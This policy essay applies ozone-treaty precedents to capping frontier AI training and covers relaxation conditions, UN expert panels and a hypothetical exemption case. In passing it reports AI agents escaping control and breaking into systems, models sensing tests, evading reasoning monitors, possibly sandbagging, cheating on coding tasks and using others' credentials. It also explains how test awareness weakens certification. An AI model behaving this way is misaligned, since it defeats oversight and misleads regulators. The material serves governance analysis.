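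An agreement between companies in one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before somebody else did. The United States and China could therefore start a limit by themselves, but they would have to bring in everyone else fairly quickly. The Montreal Protocol grew in much the same way, but there the United States, which had the leading industry, had negotiators among those pushing hardest for a treaty. On AI, the American president and Xi Jinping met in September and agreed on a line for reporting emergencies, but not on a slowdown.

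Nuclear arms control is a more hopeful precedent. Lee recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate once they saw that their weapons could destroy both of them. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) also points to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have learned to manage. The comparison is weaker than it looks for a ban on superintelligence, because the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let five countries keep theirs and asked the rest not to build any, while such a ban would require the most from the countries closest to having superintelligence.

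### Could trade bring outsiders in?

Trade pressure worked for ozone because countries outside the treaty lost customers as others joined. Trager's standards body would use the same pressure, and the AI supply chain would give it more leverage. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the chips themselves. Trager wants such suppliers, along with German optical equipment makers and South Korean memory makers, to refuse to sell to poorly regulated countries. The EU already bars AI systems that break its rules from its market, and Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

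The threat of losing customers would worry an AI company, but it would matter much less to a state that wanted superintelligence for its army, because the state would not need to sell it. Cutting off the state's supply of chips is the stronger threat, but only until the state can make its own.

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it cannot threaten to withhold those chips if China refuses to join an agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports such restrictions alongside a slowdown. To bring China into an agreement, the United States would probably have to offer chips for permitted uses, much as the ozone treaty's members offered China and India money to switch to substitutes. Without such an offer, China has some reason to see a slowdown as an attempt to keep it behind.

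The pressure would also have to work on the United States. Trager thinks both governments are likely to join, especially if their trading partners do. The Netherlands and Taiwan could hurt American AI companies badly by refusing to sell to them, but both depend on the United States for defence. Nobody was in a comparable position to coerce the largest CFC producer, and the ozone treaty did not require anyone to.

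### Will the warning come early enough?

Governments signed the ozone treaty two years after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The damage was serious but gradual, so they could start with cuts that were too small and deepen them later. That approach fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience, in which people learn from limited harms before larger ones occur.

AI has already produced warnings. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Miotti cites the head of America's National Security Agency, who confirmed that Mythos had taken only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". Scholefield and colleagues think the public may accept a treaty only after concrete harm. They want governments to require companies to report incidents so that the public hears about them. Miotti's September essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*,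 argues against waiting for another warning shot.

Scher and colleagues fear that the most important failures will give no usable warning. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and some alignment problems may appear only in systems powerful enough to prevent people from correcting them. If so, years of minor incidents would reveal little about the most important danger. Incidents so far show that current agents can escape control, but they do not settle whether a much more capable agent would fail in a small way before failing seriously.

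The political response to the Hugging Face attack has been quick by the standards of 1985, but it has produced only a voluntary accord and an emergency line, not a limit. Two more years of negotiation might be acceptable if AI's dangers grow as slowly as the ozone hole did. But in September, Amodei thought that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

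## Who would decide that limits on AI can be relaxed

Governments that acted fast enough to stay ahead of such agents would be limiting AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. If someone later found out how, those governments would want to loosen the limit. The ozone treaty's members never had to plan for loosening a limit this way, because nobody expected CFC-12 to become harmless. With a temporary limit on AI, someone would have to decide when to loosen it and on what evidence.

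Without a rule for deciding when to relax a limit, the limit can outlast the danger. The recombinant DNA guidelines stayed strict for nearly 19 months after experts had judged the main fear unfounded, partly because nobody had written a procedure for changing them. A treaty could stay unchanged for much longer. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement with no clause on how it ends normally ends only if every member consents, so one government could hold the others to a limit they all thought pointless. Some governments would foresee this and refuse to join. Developers also need a rule, so that they know what standard to work towards.

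A cap on training computation also loosens without anyone deciding that it should, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of improvement that cuts the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at an unchanged cap would achieve as much after five years as a run with 243 (3^5) times the computation would today.

### What earlier treaties do about ending

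In a July 2026 paper, Finke looked for a model in nine international agreements, including nuclear arms treaties, the ban on biological weapons, the Paris climate agreement and the two ozone treaties. None contains a test for deciding whether its purpose has been achieved. They mostly provide for members that want to leave before then. The 1972 treaty on missile defences had no end date, but either side could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons under a similar clause in 2003, but many members still do not accept that it has left.

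Nobody expects nuclear warheads to become safe, so arms control negotiators had no reason to specify when everyone could build them again. Negotiators on AI would therefore have little to copy. The closest precedent may be American domestic law on car exhaust.

### Four criteria and seven kinds of condition

Finke assumes an agreement among the NATO countries and China that caps training computation and raises the cap in steps. No member can switch off another's data centres, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. A relaxation condition for raising the cap should meet four criteria:

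- Accuracy: members can meet the condition only if the danger has really fallen, even though companies will look for easier ways to satisfy it.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether members have met it, from evidence they all trust.
- Sovereignty: a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Accuracy matters most on this account, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That ranking assumes that members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke then grades seven approaches:

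| What would allow loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
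| Conditions that members write later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

The paper's text gives a lower grade on one point, rating the precedent for having no condition as low. Some other grades seem too high. As Finke concedes, a few years without incidents involving today's models would provide little evidence about the larger models that the cap had prevented. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. A single global project would end the race between companies, but it would still need a rule for when to build something more powerful.

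Only preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. It covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with problems such as cyberattacks and sudden unemployment, but it is hard to turn into something that members can check. Members could appoint a council of experts and ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the cap. Or they could ask the council to judge solutions to a list of technical problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

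A list is easier to check than a forecast, but people might complete it without making AI safe. For example, AI might solve a list of mathematical problems very quickly while nobody had yet described real-world harm in mathematical terms.

Members could also require a model to withstand attack. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A condition based on the first trial would have let members loosen the cap too early.

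A limit might need no relaxation condition if it prohibited only dangerous abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help. Finke mentions this option but considers these abilities too hard to define for now. Such a limit would also depend entirely on tests for them.

### Five years, and what happens if nobody agrees

Finke recommends combining several of the approaches. The cap would last five years. At the start, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A member could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

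The four-month notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outside country started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. But a member that leaves already has data centres, so the others would have only four months to prepare before it could resume unrestricted training.

The plan borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose members agreed to do research before they accepted limits. Under the plan, governments would accept the limit first and postpone only the rule for loosening it. This seems sensible when nobody can yet write a good rule, and the organisation could watch how safety research fares under the limit before proposing one.

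But a known end date gives developers a reason to stockpile. Finke points out that developers who expect the cap to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare, and that members might have to restrict these preparations too. Companies could buy chips, collect data and refine their algorithms on small models. Suppose that after five years they own ten times as many chips (an invented figure) and that algorithms have improved at the rate above. The first unrestricted run could then be equivalent to one 2,430 times (10 × 243) as large as the largest run before the cap. Raising the cap in steps would spread out this jump, but the steps depend on conditions that members may never agree on. A limit on chip holdings, like the one in the 2025 draft treaty, would be better protection.

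The default may matter more than the date. On the most natural reading, the cap lapses unless members agree otherwise, so a government that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the 50 per cent cut was to go ahead unless a two-thirds majority accounting for two-thirds of consumption stopped it.

Copying that rule would remove the reward for stalling, but weighting the votes by computing power would be awkward. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. The United States could therefore block any rise in the cap but China could not do so alone, so China would be unlikely to sign.

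Leaving the decision to experts would not end disagreement. Finke expects governments to disagree with a council about which dangers matter most and how cautious to be, so lets them accept or reject the proposed conditions. Interested parties would also try to influence the experts. A developer would want them to find its method safe, while a company that was ahead under the cap might prefer that they were never satisfied. The methyl bromide committee faced similar pressure over a much smaller market.

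### Two expert bodies that already exist

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest existing counterpart to the ozone panels. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in shorter briefs and in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Military AI is outside their remit, although a military lead may be what governments most want from frontier AI.

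The UN chose the scientific panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates. According to the Inquirer, the United States complained that the selection was not transparent and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, also criticises the panel, arguing that choosing which risks and opportunities count is a political act, however the mandate describes it. Choosing which dangers must be reduced before a cap can be raised would be a political act too.

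The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, found in its preliminary report of July 2026 that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. The UN (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. On 21 September, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. Its main finding, as summarised in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is that stopping that attack is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents.

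The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This makes the panel slow to warn of danger, and it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which proof may arrive too late for governments to act. The dilemma would be less severe if a limit were already in force, because waiting for consensus would then delay the benefits of AI but would not leave people exposed to the danger.

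The other body is the group of experts, led by Bengio, that wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for this series of reports on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to make it safe. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition and had full discretion over its content. The report's advisory panel includes nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU.

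| | TEAP | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What could replace each use of a chemical, how soon and at what cost? | What does existing research show about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? | What does the evidence show about general-purpose AI's abilities, risks and safety? |
| Experts | 18 to 22 members, with about 20 more on each committee | 40 members | More than 100 contributors |
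| Who appoints or nominates | Governments | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel |
| Can it judge whether a substitute is ready? | Yes, for each use | It can review published research, but has no mandate to certify anything | The same |
| Link to a binding decision | Members must review the limits at least every four years and can tighten them by vote | None; it presents its report at a yearly UN dialogue | None |

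The UN panel's members must disclose conflicts of interest, but its founding resolution has no procedure like TEAP's for excluding a member from a topic. This could soon matter because Bengio, who helps lead both AI bodies, founded LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, one of the candidate substitutes. TEAP has always used experts with a stake in the alternatives, so his role need not disqualify him from advising on AI, but letting him help decide whether Scientist AI is ready would be a poor idea.

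Neither body is a secure basis for a long agreement. The General Assembly may reconsider the UN panel's terms in the session starting in September 2027. Governments have begun to discuss a stronger body. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration on human control of AI in September. It also reports that Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

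### Why a model is harder to certify than a solvent

Hundreds of companies used CFC-113 for cleaning, so TEAP's solvents committee could find people who had tried a new solvent and had nothing to gain by praising it. Few people outside the leading AI companies know how those companies train their models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that the necessary skills and equipment are concentrated where companies build AI. A committee deciding whether to relax limits on AI would therefore have to recruit heavily from the company applying and its few rivals. Parson noticed that the ozone experts held information back when a panel's judgement could determine whether a particular firm succeeded, as an AI committee's judgement usually would.

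The experts would also have little time. The UN panel's July report cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 116 to 4,096 over the four years that may pass between TEAP's full assessments. A cap would slow the growth, but probably not enough for a four-year assessment cycle to keep up. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* 75 days later, on 17 November.

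According to the November card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Tests of solvents never had this problem. Mowshowitz quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and notes that the model did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that Astra held back because it sensed a test. That is a guess, but a panel would find it hard to rule out.

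Outside evaluators had already struggled to assess earlier models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cited test awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Another evaluator, METR, had trouble measuring the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model kept breaking the rules of its coding tasks. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, published by Transformer, reports that the model could handle tasks of about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

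A certificate could be much weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a regulator runs 3,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of test awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. If a model recognises 41.1 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,770 or so provide evidence, and the regulator can rule out only rates above about one in 590. If it recognises 95 per cent, only 150 tests provide evidence, and the regulator can rule out only rates above one in 50.

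The actual situation could be worse, because the tests that matter most are probably the easiest to recognise. A chance to seize control of a data centre is harder to stage convincingly than a request to fix a spreadsheet. If the model recognises every high-stakes test, evaluators learn from the others only how it behaves in ordinary work. OpenAI accepts in its September card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

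Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by having it continue real conversations that began with an older model. OpenAI used this method on its own employees' coding tasks before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. In about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI also uses AI agents that try to make a model misbehave and adapt each attempt to its last response. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. A panel could use both methods, but it would need the companies' private conversations and a lot of computing power.

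### An illustration: a request to train above the cap

The following hypothetical case applies the ozone treaty's procedure for essential-use exemptions to an agreement that caps training at 10^24 operations and whose members meet every November.

Suppose that in January a company asks its government for permission to train one model with 4 × 10^24 operations, mainly to design new antibiotics. It has to explain why society needs the model and why narrow tools and existing models are not good enough. It also has to argue that the model would be safe. Under the inhaler procedure, a company had to show that patients needed CFCs, but it did not have to prove that CFCs were harmless.

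The government finds the case reasonable and nominates the request in February, nine months before the meeting. The agreement's expert panel passes it to a committee. The company's employees must stay out of the discussion, while its rivals' employees may ask questions but not take part in the decision. The committee examines a smaller model that the company has trained by the same method within the cap. It replays real conversations, uses its own agents to try to provoke misbehaviour, and compares the model's answers with the model's internal activity.

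The committee finds no serious misbehaviour, but the model recognised many of the tests. Most members think the evidence supports a run of 2 × 10^24 operations. Two dissent because a larger model might behave differently from the small one. In August the panel records the dissent and recommends the lower figure, with pauses for testing during the run and no release before a second report.

Governments discuss the report and vote in November. They have to consider that the approval would give one country's company a lead, which the panel could not take into account. A rival government might vote against it for that reason alone, or demand the same permission for a company of its own. The governments approve 2 × 10^24 operations for a single run and invite other developers to apply on the same terms.

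They believe that they have allowed half of what the company wanted. But if algorithms have kept improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the model it described in February now needs only

4 × 10^24 × 3^(−0.75) ≈ 1.8 × 10^24

operations, because nine months is 0.75 of a year. The company can therefore train the whole of the model it first asked for. To avoid this, members would have to decide faster, adjust the allowance for better algorithms or define it by what the model can do, which again depends on tests.

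A mistake would also be harder to correct than it was with inhalers. When members approved too much CFC, some of it sat in storage, and they could allow less the following year. A trained model is a file that people can copy or steal, so refusing the company's next request would not undo the damage. The checks during training would therefore matter more than the November vote, and the inspectors would need the power to stop the run at once.
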